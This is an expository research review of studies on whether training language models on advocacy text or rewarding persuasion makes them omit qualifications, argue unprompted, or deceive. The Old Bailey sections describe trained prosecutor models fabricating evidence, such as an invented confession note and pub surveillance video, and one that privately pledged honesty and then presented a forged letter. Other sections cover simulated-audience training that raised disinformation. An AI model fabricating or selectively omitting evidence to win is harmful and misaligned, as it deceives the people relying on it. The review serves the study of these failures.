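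The judge saw the question, the claim and the quotations, but not the guideline. Suppose a guideline recommends a drug for adults with diabetes unless they have kidney disease, and a model quotes everything before "unless". The quotation supports the claim that the guideline recommends the drug for adults with diabetes, and the judge cannot discover the exception. The new instruction does not solve this problem because it requires only that quotations support the claim, though longer quotations may happen to include more exceptions.

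In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) measured which passages models cite, classifying the passages by relevance rather than by the side they supported. Medical experts marked which of the passages supplied to a model contained facts needed for a good answer. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages and Llama 3.1 8B cited 27.4%. These figures do not show that the models tend to favour one conclusion, because an uncited passage could contain a warning or repeat something the model had already cited.

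A model also tended to leave out information from passages it did not cite. When GPT-4o received the evidence for an essential fact but did not cite it, it included the fact 58.8% of the time, compared with 63.2% when it answered the same questions without any passages. When it did cite the evidence, the rate rose from 63.7% without passages to 66.8% with them. This is only an association, but it suggests that poor selection of sources can affect an answer's content as well as its citations.

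### The missing experiment

A limited search found no experiment that trains a model on debate evidence or legal briefs and then measures selective quotation. Roush and colleagues trained models on debate cards, but none of their metrics measured omitted qualifications. Their dataset would make such an experiment fairly easy to run.

A researcher could start with a few thousand excerpts that each contain a finding and at least one qualification that weakens the original tag. The same excerpts would then supply three training corpora:

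| Corpus | Claim | Quotation |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | The debater's tag | Only words that help the tag |
| Fair | A claim on the same side, limited to what the excerpt supports | The finding and its main qualification |
| Control | None | The whole excerpt, without highlighting |

The one-sided and fair corpora should have the same number of quoted words, because longer quotations include more qualifications by chance. Both sides of every topic should appear equally often, so that political slant does not distort the result. The control corpus would show how much of any change comes from the subject matter alone.

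The researcher would train a copy of the same model on each corpus and test the copies on new reports about unrelated subjects. For each report, the researcher would ask for quotations that support a given claim, and would also ask an open question about what the report found, to be answered with quotations.

Before seeing any answers, annotators would list the qualifications that a reader needs to judge the claim or answer the question. The score for an answer would be:

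omission score = listed qualifications missing from the answer / all listed qualifications

For the bus-lane report, the list would contain the drivers' 5% and the engineers' doubt. An answer that quotes only the 8% omits both and scores 1, while one that also mentions the drivers' 5% scores 0.5. Annotators should count paraphrases as well as quotations, and should not know which model wrote the answer. They would record misquotations and fabrications separately, and would also record the answer's length, because a model could score 0 by copying out the whole report.

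*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) identifies eight types of omission in news, such as missing comparisons, consequences and viewpoints, which could help annotators draw up their lists. But real news left out complexity more often than false news did, so simplifying an issue does not by itself indicate deception. The lists should include only qualifications that change what a reader ought to conclude. A second group could test this by rating the claim after reading the model's quotation, and again after reading the whole report.

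If training on the one-sided corpus raises the omission score only when the user asks for support, the model has learned to leave out qualifications when asked to advocate, but if the score also rises on the open question, the model has become disposed to leave them out even without being asked to take a side. With 500 test reports and one qualification for each, a difference between 50% and 40% would be about three times its standard error. The researcher would still need to repeat the training several times, because separate runs can differ by chance.

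An experiment with briefs would take more work, because a brief seldom reproduces the text around its quotations. Woo and colleagues' collection links passages in briefs to the court decisions they cite, so a researcher could recover some of that context. Annotators should score adverse precedents and adverse facts separately, because lawyers have different duties to disclose them.

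## Persuasive skill learned by copying advocates

In the largest experiment on the question, training a model to imitate successful advocates did not make it more persuasive, although a smaller experiment found a modest gain. The answer also depends on how researchers measure persuasiveness, because text can sound persuasive without changing anyone's mind.

### Sounding persuasive and changing minds

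Suppose a model writes a message in favour of the bus lane. A researcher could measure its persuasiveness in four ways:

| Measure | What the researcher records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive style | Whether the message uses emotive words, appeals to evidence and similar techniques | Readers may notice the techniques and ignore them |
| Rated persuasiveness | How convincing a person or a model thinks the message is | Judges may be bad at predicting its effect on other people |
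| Engagement | How many people like it, share it or click on it | The likes may come from passengers who already agreed |
| Attitude change | How far readers' support for the lane moves, compared with a control group | The change may fade within weeks |

Only attitude change measures persuasive skill, the ability to move an audience's beliefs.

*Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) is about style. Annotators compared 2,697 pairs of short texts and marked which one used more persuasive language, and by how much. A program then learned to predict their scores. A developer could use it to detect that a model has started to write like an advertiser, but not to find out whether the model's text persuades readers.

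Professionals also find it hard to predict what works. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, studied more than 1,000 advertisements from a large company. The marketers' spending on an advertisement, which should reflect their confidence in it, had a correlation of only 0.08 with its clicks.

To measure attitude change, a researcher assigns people at random to read the message or not, and compares their attitudes afterwards:

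effect = mean attitude of readers − mean attitude of the control group

If support for the lane ends at 58 out of 100 among readers and 50 in the control group, the effect is 8 points.

### Learning from promotional tweets

Singh and colleagues also made an early attempt to train a model on successful marketing copy. They collected 1.57 million pairs of tweets from company accounts. The same account had posted both tweets in a pair within 45 days of each other, and the two had similar content but very different numbers of likes. They fine-tuned Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, to predict a tweet's likes and to rewrite the less popular tweet in a pair as the more popular one.

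They compared the models' tweets in a tournament scored with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, then:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The best fine-tuned version averaged 1,304, compared with 1,251 for GPT-4o and 1,213 for the larger, older GPT-4. At those scores, the small fine-tuned model would beat GPT-4 about 63% of the time.

The judge was another model, which Singh and colleagues had fine-tuned on the same collection of tweets, including the ones reserved for testing. The small model had learned from much the same examples as its judge, which gave it an advantage over GPT-4. Singh and colleagues also used data from human readers, but in those tests the models predicted how people had reacted to existing texts and didn't try to persuade them. The experiment shows that a small model can learn which wording tends to get likes,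 but not that the tweets changed readers' minds.

### Copying successful conversations

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured attitude change on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). Their three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about an issue, discussed the issue with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statements again. The conversations averaged about nine minutes.

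Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from it, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

The second experiment tested two ways of making Llama 3.1 more persuasive, using a small version with 8 billion parameters and a large one with 405 billion. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, Hackenburg and colleagues trained the models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from their first experiment. The advocates in these conversations were language models, so this tested the effect of copying successful arguments, but not of copying lawyers or debaters.

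The second method used a reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a conversation would be from what had been said so far. At each turn, Llama generated at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. Unlike reinforcement learning, this method leaves the model that writes the replies unchanged.

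| Method | Effect on attitude change | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | +0.26 points (p = .230) | +4.89 points |
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 points (p < .001) | −2.22 points |

If fine-tuning did nothing, a difference this large would still appear by chance 23% of the time (p = .230). The implied 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7 points, so a large gain from fine-tuning is unlikely. The reward model raised the small Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making the Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

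### Why selecting replies worked better

One possible reason is that a conversation can succeed without a skilled persuader. Some people change their minds easily, and some give a different answer the second time for no particular reason. Suppose that the quality of the arguments varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 3 points, and everything else that affects the result varies with a standard deviation of 20. A researcher who keeps the most successful sixth of the conversations will find that attitudes in them moved about 30 points more than average. But the arguments in them will be only slightly better than average:

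30 × 3² / (3² + 20²) ≈ 0.7 points

These standard deviations are invented, but if the real ones are close, a model trained on the winning conversations would mostly copy ordinary arguments that happened to reach persuadable people. The reward model learns from equally noisy results, but it can average over tens of thousands of them. It then compares several replies to the same person at the same point in the conversation, so differences between people matter much less.

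Selection also depends on having different replies to choose from. If the predicted scores of the 12 replies follow a bell curve, the best one will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, which is a small improvement when the replies are much alike. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this may be why the reward model helped commercial models less, by 0.63 points on average.

Llama may also have had little left to learn from imitation because it had already seen a great deal of advocacy in pretraining. Recent models can argue very well without special training. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were more persuasive than human experts, including elite debaters, when given only a prompt to provide information. As with the models that wrote headings for legal briefs, it is unclear how much of this skill came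 from advocacy text.

### Information density and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for what the persuasive conversations had in common by giving the models eight prompts. The most effective was an instruction to present plenty of facts and evidence, which shifted people's opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing, were less effective than this basic prompt.

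Information density here means the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. Across the prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more attitude change. Density accounted for an estimated 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion between all the conditions tested. The reward model's choices fit this pattern, adding about one claim per conversation to Llama's arguments.

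Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. On a sample of messages, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to lower that figure. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o went from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. The number of inaccurate claims therefore rose from about two per conversation to more than nine.

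In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, conversations shifted people's views by 15.9 points on average and contained 22.1 claims, 29.7% of which were inaccurate.

The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the large Llama to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but the model became no more persuasive. This test was weak because the instruction raised inaccuracy so little. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the total number of claims was taken into account, which suggests that models simply make more mistakes when they produce many claims quickly.

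Fine-tuning made the Llama models more accurate, perhaps because many of the conversations they copied came from GPT-4o, which was more accurate than the small Llama. But the accuracy scores don't reflect omissions, because the fact-checking model rated each claim separately.

### A smaller study in which copying helped

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that persuasive fine-tuning made language models more persuasive. They randomly divided 835 Americans into five groups. Everyone read a text on each of ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny, and rated their agreement before and after reading. All the texts except the neutral ones were tailored to the reader's background and values.

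| Group | Source of the texts | Mean change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | One sentence stating the claim, without any argument | 0.056 |
| Earlier stage | Llama 3.1 8B after preliminary fine-tuning, which made it more willing to write persuasively | 0.103 |
| Persuasive fine-tuning | The earlier-stage model after training on pairs of claims and arguments | 0.178 |
| Preference optimisation | The persuasively fine-tuned model after training to favour the more persuasive of two arguments | 0.185 |
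| GPT-4 | GPT-4, with a prompt asking it to persuade | 0.055 |

A control is necessary because the neutral group became slightly more favourable to the claims without reading any argument. This shift accounts for almost a third of the raw change in the persuasive fine-tuning group.

Dalmiere and colleagues report the gains as Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For persuasive fine-tuning compared with the earlier stage:

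d = (0.178 − 0.103) / 0.254 ≈ 0.30

If the changes followed a bell curve, a random reader from the fine-tuning group would move further than one from the earlier-stage group about 58% of the time.

Preference optimisation added almost nothing (d = 0.03). It used pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' ratings more. Both arguments came from the collection already used for fine-tuning, so there may have been little new to learn. The study was also too small to rule out a modest benefit (d up to about 0.24).

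No group read texts from a model with persuasive fine-tuning alone, or from Llama without either stage. If the earlier stage made the model argue worse, persuasive fine-tuning may only have reversed that. The final model could then be no more persuasive than the original Llama with a good prompt.

In Dalmiere and colleagues' study, GPT-4's tailored arguments surprisingly moved people no more than a single neutral sentence did. GPT-4o's written messages in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, by contrast, had an effect of about 7 points out of 100. The GPT-4 texts may have been unusually weak, in which case beating them would not show much skill.

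### Why the two studies may differ

In the 76,977-person study, the gain in persuasiveness came from the reward model, and fine-tuning made no significant difference. Dalmiere and colleagues nevertheless describe that study as evidence for targeted fine-tuning and present their own result as consistent with it. Both studies can still be right, because they differ in several ways.

The most important difference is probably the starting point. Hackenburg and colleagues' Llama models had already learned to hold ordinary conversations, and every version was prompted to persuade, so fine-tuning had to improve on models that could already argue competently. Dalmiere and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with one that had not previously been trained on persuasive arguments, which left more room for improvement.

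The training text also matched the test more closely in the smaller study, because the model learned from standalone arguments for a claim and then had to write the same kind. In a conversation, a persuader also has to respond to objections, and copying past conversations may not teach a model which reply suits a new person.

Chance may also explain part of the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues registered their studies in advance, and their second experiment alone had 27,605 participants. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their work. They estimated the advantage of persuasive fine-tuning at 0.146 for readers who began with low agreement but only 0.019 for those who began with high agreement, perhaps because readers who already agreed could not agree much more.

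Together, the studies suggest that learning to copy arguments can help a model that argues poorly, but adds little to one that already argues well. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning two chatbots on persuasive arguments, an ordinary one and one that argues badly, and comparing how well each argues before and after.

### Learning to ask but not to refuse

A model also learns the persuader's role from persuasive dialogues, including what a persuader never has to do. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*. Fifteen models played 1,049 games in which one model asked for money and another held $100 and was told to keep as much of it as possible.

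Sadab and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of one of the models, the small open Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 dialogues about subjects such as charity, health and finance. The assistant was the persuader in every dialogue, so it almost never had to refuse a request. When the fine-tuned copy held the money, it gave away 83.5% on average, compared with 12.4% for the original model. It made a concession on its first turn in 71% of games, compared with 14% for the original.

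The copy was hardly better than the original at asking for money. It collected 19.8% of the other models' money, while the original collected about 18%, excluding games that ended on the first turn because of a technical failure. The published figure for the original is 9.1% because it includes those games, 35 of the original's roughly 70 as the asker, and counts them as zero.

The lack of refusals plausibly explains the copy's generosity, but Sadab and colleagues did not train another copy on persuasive dialogues that included refusals. They had also edited the dialogues to remove hedging and to begin most of the assistant's turns with a short expression of empathy, which could have made the model more agreeable. They separately trained a smaller model on 842 turns from games in which the holder kept all its money. Its losses fell from 94.8% to 1.0%, so examples of clear refusals can change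 this behaviour.

Askers' style in the tournament also varied much more than the amount they raised. In half the games, askers had instructions to raise money for one person, and in the other half for a group. They named a particular person in 80% of their messages when raising money for one person and 44% when raising it for a group, but they collected nearly the same amount, 19.8% and 22.0%. The askers were writing to other models, so people might respond differently.

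Debate cards have a gap similar to the one in these dialogues. They show debaters making arguments, but not deciding whether to accept someone else's. A model trained mainly on cards might therefore argue fluently but judge other people's arguments badly, though nobody has tested this.

### Do models persuade without being asked?

In attitude-change experiments, researchers usually tell the model to persuade, so the results can't show whether it would persuade unasked. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between chatbots and users. The opening questions came from Reddit forums on politics, marketing, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects. Another model checked the chatbots' replies against a list of 40 persuasive techniques.

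In ordinary conversations, the study found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 chatbot replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human replies to the same Reddit posts. The chatbots used logical appeals most often, in 68.9% of their replies, compared with 22.6% of the human ones.

The first figure is less alarming than it sounds because the list includes encouragement and logical reasoning, which almost any helpful answer contains. A librarian who explains why the engineers were uncertain about the bus lane is making a logical appeal without advocating anything. Longer replies also have more room for techniques. The audit measured style, and Poungpeth and colleagues caution that the presence of a technique does not mean that a message persuades.

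In ordinary conversations, about 21% of chatbot replies encouraged the user to reflect on the question. When the chatbots were told to persuade, this fell to 3.7%, and selective framing became much more common. Their ordinary replies therefore differed from deliberate advocacy, even though nearly all of those replies contained some persuasive technique.

The audit cannot show whether training on advocacy caused any of this, because it compared finished products. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training directly by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, on arguments about uncontroversial subjects. They used the same collection of arguments as Dalmiere and colleagues, but first removed 280 that had been written to deceive. Dalmiere and colleagues mention no such step and did not check whether their model's arguments were accurate.

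Simulated users then told the model that they doubted a claim, and a judge model recorded whether the first model argued for the claim in its first reply. The first model had no instructions to persuade anyone. For harmless matters of opinion, fine-tuning raised the rate from 59% to 72%. For conspiracy theories, which the training arguments did not cover, it rose from 23% to 59%. For controversial claims, the rate barely changed, from 78% to 77%.

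The style of the replies also changed. When a user saw little difference between fresh and bottled juice, the original model mentioned advantages of both, while the fine-tuned one called the taste of fresh juice "simply unparalleled". On controversial subjects, the fine-tuned model sometimes argued firmly against the claim rather than for it, which the test did not count as persuasion, so the figures may understate how much more often it took a side.

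This is the most direct evidence that copying arguments can give a model a disposition to advocate, even when the arguments are truthful and harmless. But Chang and colleagues used only one small model and one collection of arguments. They did not train a comparison copy on balanced answers to the same claims, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the one-sidedness of the arguments and how much from fine-tuning on short, opinionated text of any kind. They also counted how often the model tried to persuade, without measuring whether it succeeded, so the fine-tuned model may have become more insistent without becoming more persuasive.

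## Rewarding success: when training to win brings deception

A developer who wants a persuasive model doesn't have to supply arguments for it to copy. The model can write its own, and training can reward the ones that win. The argument that this leads to deception has three premises:

1. The reward counts whether the audience changed its mind, and nothing else.
2. Some misleading tactics change minds better than the honest ones the model would otherwise use.
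3. Training finds those tactics and makes them more common.

If all three hold, training a model to win will make it mislead people more often. People often state the second premise too weakly, as the claim that some misleading tactics work. If an invented passenger survey persuades 5% of readers and the engineers' real figure of 8% persuades 6%, training will favour the real figure.

The conclusion concerns what a model writes, whether or not it could recognise the claim as false. Recognition needs separate tests.

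### How a reward spreads a tactic

In one common form of reinforcement learning, called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task. The procedure then compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model tries four times to persuade a sceptical official to keep the bus lane, and the attempts receive rewards of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. Only the last one invents a passenger survey. The average reward is 0.5, so the last attempt has an advantage of about 1.6 standard deviations, and training makes all its words more likely, including the ones about the survey.

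Training can reinforce a tactic only after the model has tried it, at least occasionally. The procedure also can't separate the persuasive parts of a message from the rest, so an invented detail can become more common for a while because it appeared beside a good argument.

### Simulated customers, voters and followers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competition for an audience makes models less honest. Their models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source in all three tasks. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, each of whom read two competing messages and chose one.

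They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, by two methods. In rejection fine-tuning, a model writes two messages, the audience votes, and the model learns to reproduce the winner along with the reasoning that preceded it. This is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own writing, and the reward acts only by choosing the examples. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each listener thought of both messages:

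loss = −log P(winner | source) − Σ log P(listener's thoughts | source, both messages)

After the models were trained, GPT-4o checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for several kinds of harm. The best-known results are the pairs of percentages in the paper's abstract, in which gains and harms are calculated differently. For the gains, each trained model competed against its untrained version, and winning 50% of the choices would be a tie. "6.3% more sales" therefore means that the trained model won 56.3% of them. The harms are changes relative to the untrained model's rate. Deceptive marketing rose from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, which is a relative increase of 14.0%, or about three more deceptive pitches in every thousand.

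| Setting | Reported gain | Reported harm | Rate before and after | Same training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 14.0% more deceptive marketing | 2.28% to 2.60% | No |
| Elections | 4.9% | 22.3% more disinformation | 5.70% to 6.97% | No |
| Elections | 4.9% | 12.5% more populist rhetoric | 26.69% to 30.01% | No |
| Social media | 7.5% | 188.6% more disinformation | 1.66% to 4.79% | Yes |
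| Social media | 7.5% | 16.3% more encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.60% to 1.86% | Yes |

The sales figures combine the gain from one training method with the harm from the other. Deceptive marketing rose by 5.7% in the run that gained 6.3 points and by 14.0% in the run that gained 5.9 points. The election figures combine Llama's gain with Qwen's harms.

The 14.0% also depends on a single run of the check. GPT-4o ran each check three times, and in two of those runs it found the same rate of deceptive marketing, 2.54%, before and after training. The rise in disinformation on social media is much better supported, because all three runs found a rate of about 1.7% before training and 4.8% after. But on the same task Llama's disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though Llama also became better at winning.

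"Disinformation" here refers to a number that does not appear in the source. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave 80. One pitch was labeled deceptive marketing because it praised the "soft and flexible silicone" of a watch case whose description never mentioned silicone. Populist rhetoric, such as a promise to "take back" the country, may be objectionable without being false.

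Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. El and Zou then repeated the experiment with listeners described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Deceptive marketing and populist rhetoric rose again, but election disinformation did not rise on average, even though the vote gains were larger than before.

In Qwen's sales pitches, too, the rate of deceptive marketing rose from 0.91% to 1.43% after rejection fine-tuning, while sales barely changed. Nobody trained a comparison model on randomly chosen pitches, so some of the increase may come from fine-tuning Qwen on its own writing, regardless of which pitches the audience preferred.

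Misleading messages can explain only a small part of the gains. Even if all of the 2.60% of pitches flagged as deceptive won their contests, and half would have won anyway, they would account for only 1.3 points of the 5.9-point gain in the model's win rate. Unless GPT-4o missed a great many deceptive pitches, the trained model won mainly with pitches that passed the checks.

### Prosecutors at the Old Bailey

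A stronger test needs a setting where misleading claims are easy to identify. Wei and colleagues used 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence, visible to the model playing the prosecutor but not to the one playing the juror. Comparing each claim with the list shows whether the prosecutor has fabricated or misrepresented evidence. In an open debate about bus lanes, a checker might have to search the whole literature to establish that a cited survey did not exist.

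The prosecutor argues for three rounds. The reward is the change in the juror's probability of guilt from the start (μ₀) to the end (μ₃), plus a small bonus for formatting (f):

r = (μ₃ − μ₀) + 0.1f

A neutral juror starts at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, trained on 1,121 of the cases and tested on the other 100.

The prosecutor's instructions included "Be honest about what you present", but nothing in the reward enforced this. The juror's instructions warned that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but added that whatever it revealed was always true, so the juror was not prepared for invented evidence. There was also no defence lawyer, so the setup lacked most of what restrains a real prosecutor.

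After 100 training steps, both models moved the stubborn juror by 0.86 on average, close to the maximum of 0.9. Before training, the smaller model had moved it by 0.49 and the larger by 0.37. Meanwhile, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The smaller model fabricated something in 73% of games after training with a neutral juror, and in nearly all games after training with a stubborn one. Fabrication also rose in two settings the models had not trained on, one with a seller inviting a buyer to view a house and one with a nutritionist advising a patient.

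In one test case, two men, Ackerman and Gutteridge, were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor's first argument relied mostly on real evidence, such as the clothes found under a bed, and raised the juror's probability of guilt from 0.10 to 0.45. The juror replied that there was no confession and no eyewitness to the theft. In the next round, the prosecutor produced a note in Gutteridge's handwriting that read "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also described surveillance video from a pub, with times to the minute, although the trial records end in 1913.

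The juror's reply indicated what kind of evidence would be convincing, and the model invented it. In the same transcript, the prosecutor also misrepresented the evidence by saying that only Gutteridge could enter the room where the clothes were found, although a constable had testified that the key was on the outside of the door.

Another Qwen model counted the fabrications conservatively. It included only specific new facts, such as a named person, a document or a date, and left out doubtful cases and unjustified inferences. Human annotators agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 games, but they had seen those verdicts before judging them, and none of the games came from the models trained only to persuade.

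### Which tactics earned the reward

The Old Bailey experiment also tests the second premise. Wei and colleagues labelled 8,800 games for 42 persuasive tactics, 11 of which they classed as misaligned. For each tactic, they measured:

adjusted correlation = Corr(use − expected use, belief − expected belief)

"Belief" is the juror's final probability of guilt. The expected values depend on the case, the prosecutor model and the type of prompt. Subtracting them prevents a tactic from looking effective merely because prosecutors used it in cases with strong evidence.

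Fabrication, misrepresentation and "belief coercion" (telling the juror what to believe) were among the tactics most strongly associated with a high final belief. They were also the misaligned tactics that increased most during training. Some honest tactics, including logical argument, had positive associations too.

This correlation supports the second premise but doesn't prove it. Games with fabrications may also have had more confident or detailed arguments, which could explain why they were more persuasive. A better test would add an invented witness to randomly chosen arguments and leave the rest of each argument unchanged.

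### Does the model recognise its own fabrications?

Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each prosecutor before training, halfway through and at the end. They then asked each version of the model whether the claims were true. One form of the question gave the model only the case, the evidence and the claim. The other replayed the trial up to the moment before the fabrication, then had the judge interrupt and demand a truthful answer for the court record.

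Fabrications from later in training, such as surveillance video in a Victorian pub, were easier to recognise, but later versions of the model were worse at recognising any given set of fabrications. Models also accepted more fabrications as true when they answered in the role of prosecutor.

They conclude that some fabrications are deception, because the model can tell that the evidence does not support them, and others are hallucinations that the model itself accepts. The courtroom question can't fully separate the two, because a model that answers "true" may be mistaken or may be keeping up the story it has learned to tell. A "true" answer to the plain question is better evidence of a mistake, because the model is no longer trying to persuade anyone.

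### What reduced the deception

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies. The simplest was to list the forbidden tactics in the prompt. They also fine-tuned the prosecutors on 614 clean demonstrations, meaning complete games in which the auditing model had found no misaligned tactic. The demonstrations came from either the prosecutor's own original version or GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model.

| Remedy | When measured | Change in misaligned tactics per game, Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
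|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden tactics | Before reward training | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| List and its own clean demonstrations | Before reward training | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| List and GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations | Before reward training | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| List and penalty | After 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| List, GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations and penalty | After 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% |

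The demonstrations helped at first, but their effect faded once training rewarded only persuasion. Models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini remained somewhat more honest than the others. One trained model acting as prosecutor had the list in its prompt and wrote in its private reasoning that it would make no false claims, but it then presented an invented letter as its "irrefutable evidence".

The penalty changes the reward itself:

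r = (μ₃ − μ₀) + 0.1f − 0.3 × (number of misaligned tactics used)

The penalty worked, but the models gained less persuasiveness. Over 200 steps, the penalised models without demonstrations increased their effect on the juror by about 27%. When rewarded only for persuasion, the same two models had increased theirs by 76% and 132% in half as many steps, though they started from a different prompt. Adding demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini raised the penalised models' gains to 31% for the smaller model and 48.5% for the larger. Both then had a balance of persuasion and honesty comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

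The penalty reduced coercive tactics more than distortive ones such as fabrication. This may be partly because of how the penalty is calculated. It counts each type of tactic once per game, so a prosecutor that has already invented one witness can invent five more without further penalty. Fabrication also still increases the prosecutor's reward whenever it raises the juror's final belief by more than 0.3. Penalizing every fabricated claim would fix the first problem, but nobody has tested this on these games.

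A third approach was to train the prosecutors to detect fabrications while they learned to persuade. Real evidence items averaged about 33 words and extracted fabrications about 10, so a model could have told them apart by length. The researchers therefore added real items with one detail changed, as well as accurate paraphrases. The prosecutors became nearly perfect at detection but used almost as many misaligned tactics as before. The penalised models misled less without becoming much better at detection, which suggests that the reward influenced deception more than the ability to recognise fabrications did.

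None of these remedies was meant to make the prosecutor fair. The 11 forbidden tactics do not include omission, and the permitted ones include emphasising only the positive or negative side of the information. Selective quotation would therefore pass an audit based on these rules. In the case of the sailor's bag, the penalised prosecutor raised the juror's belief to 0.82 by the second round without inventing a note or video, but it left out Mrs Ackerman's testimony that she had carried the bag into the front room herself.

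### Can a model win honestly?

Honest arguments can also change minds, so training a model to win might just make its honest arguments better. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) is based on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a persuader gains by choosing what to reveal and never lies.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that the bus lane benefits the city, and will keep it if the chance reaches 50%. The bus company commissions a study and publishes its design in advance. If the lane is beneficial, the study will always report success. If it isn't, the study will still report success three times out of seven. Then:

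P(success reported) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

P(beneficial | success reported) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The official keeps the lane 60% of the time, twice as often as the lane is beneficial, although she knows exactly how the study works. This kind of influence is limited because a rational listener allows for the persuader's motives, so the probability the official assigns to the lane being beneficial must still average 30% across all possible reports.

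That limit does not appear to hold for the Old Bailey juror, whose belief in guilt started at 10% and averaged about 96% after the trained prosecutors had finished. Either far more than 10% of the defendants were guilty, or the juror gave the prosecutors' arguments much too much weight. The theory also assumes that the persuader commits to a method of disclosure known to the listener, but a trained prosecutor makes no such commitment and can write anything.

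Cheng and You trained Llama 3.2 3B to change another model's position on a seven-point scale, with the change as the reward. The claims it argued about came from collections of online debates and opinion, including debate.org and Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, but training did not reward it for imitating what people had written there. Over three rounds, the average shift it produced rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, produced a shift of 1.27 points without this training.

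The small model also became more persuasive to two listeners it had not trained with, so it had learned more than one listener's weaknesses. The most common strategies in the messages that models wrote in these exchanges were appeals to evidence, credibility and impact. However, the classifier used to label the messages could detect an appeal to evidence without establishing that the evidence existed, and the main results include no measure of deception. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding persuasion made the model more persuasive, but leaves open whether it also made the model less honest.

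Two other studies partly support the hope for honest persuasion. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), training rewarded changes in the listener's belief during the conversation as well as at the end. The model learned to find out what the listener thought before arguing. A model can do this without deceiving anyone, though the prosecutor in the case of the sailor's bag used the juror's doubts to decide what to invent. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that models argue subjective questions more persuasively when they defend the side they already favour.

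Rewarding a model for winning arguments can still lead it to deceive, even when honest tactics are available. Whether it does depends on which tactics earn the most reward with a particular audience and how easily the model discovers them. If the audience can't check anything, the model can invent facts with little risk of losing reward.

### Simulated audiences and small models

People may be harder to fool than the simulated juror. A human juror would probably question a surveillance camera in a Victorian pub. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that models agreed only slightly with people about which arguments change minds. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and staying on topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. An invented handwriting expert might therefore persuade a simulated juror more easily than a human one.

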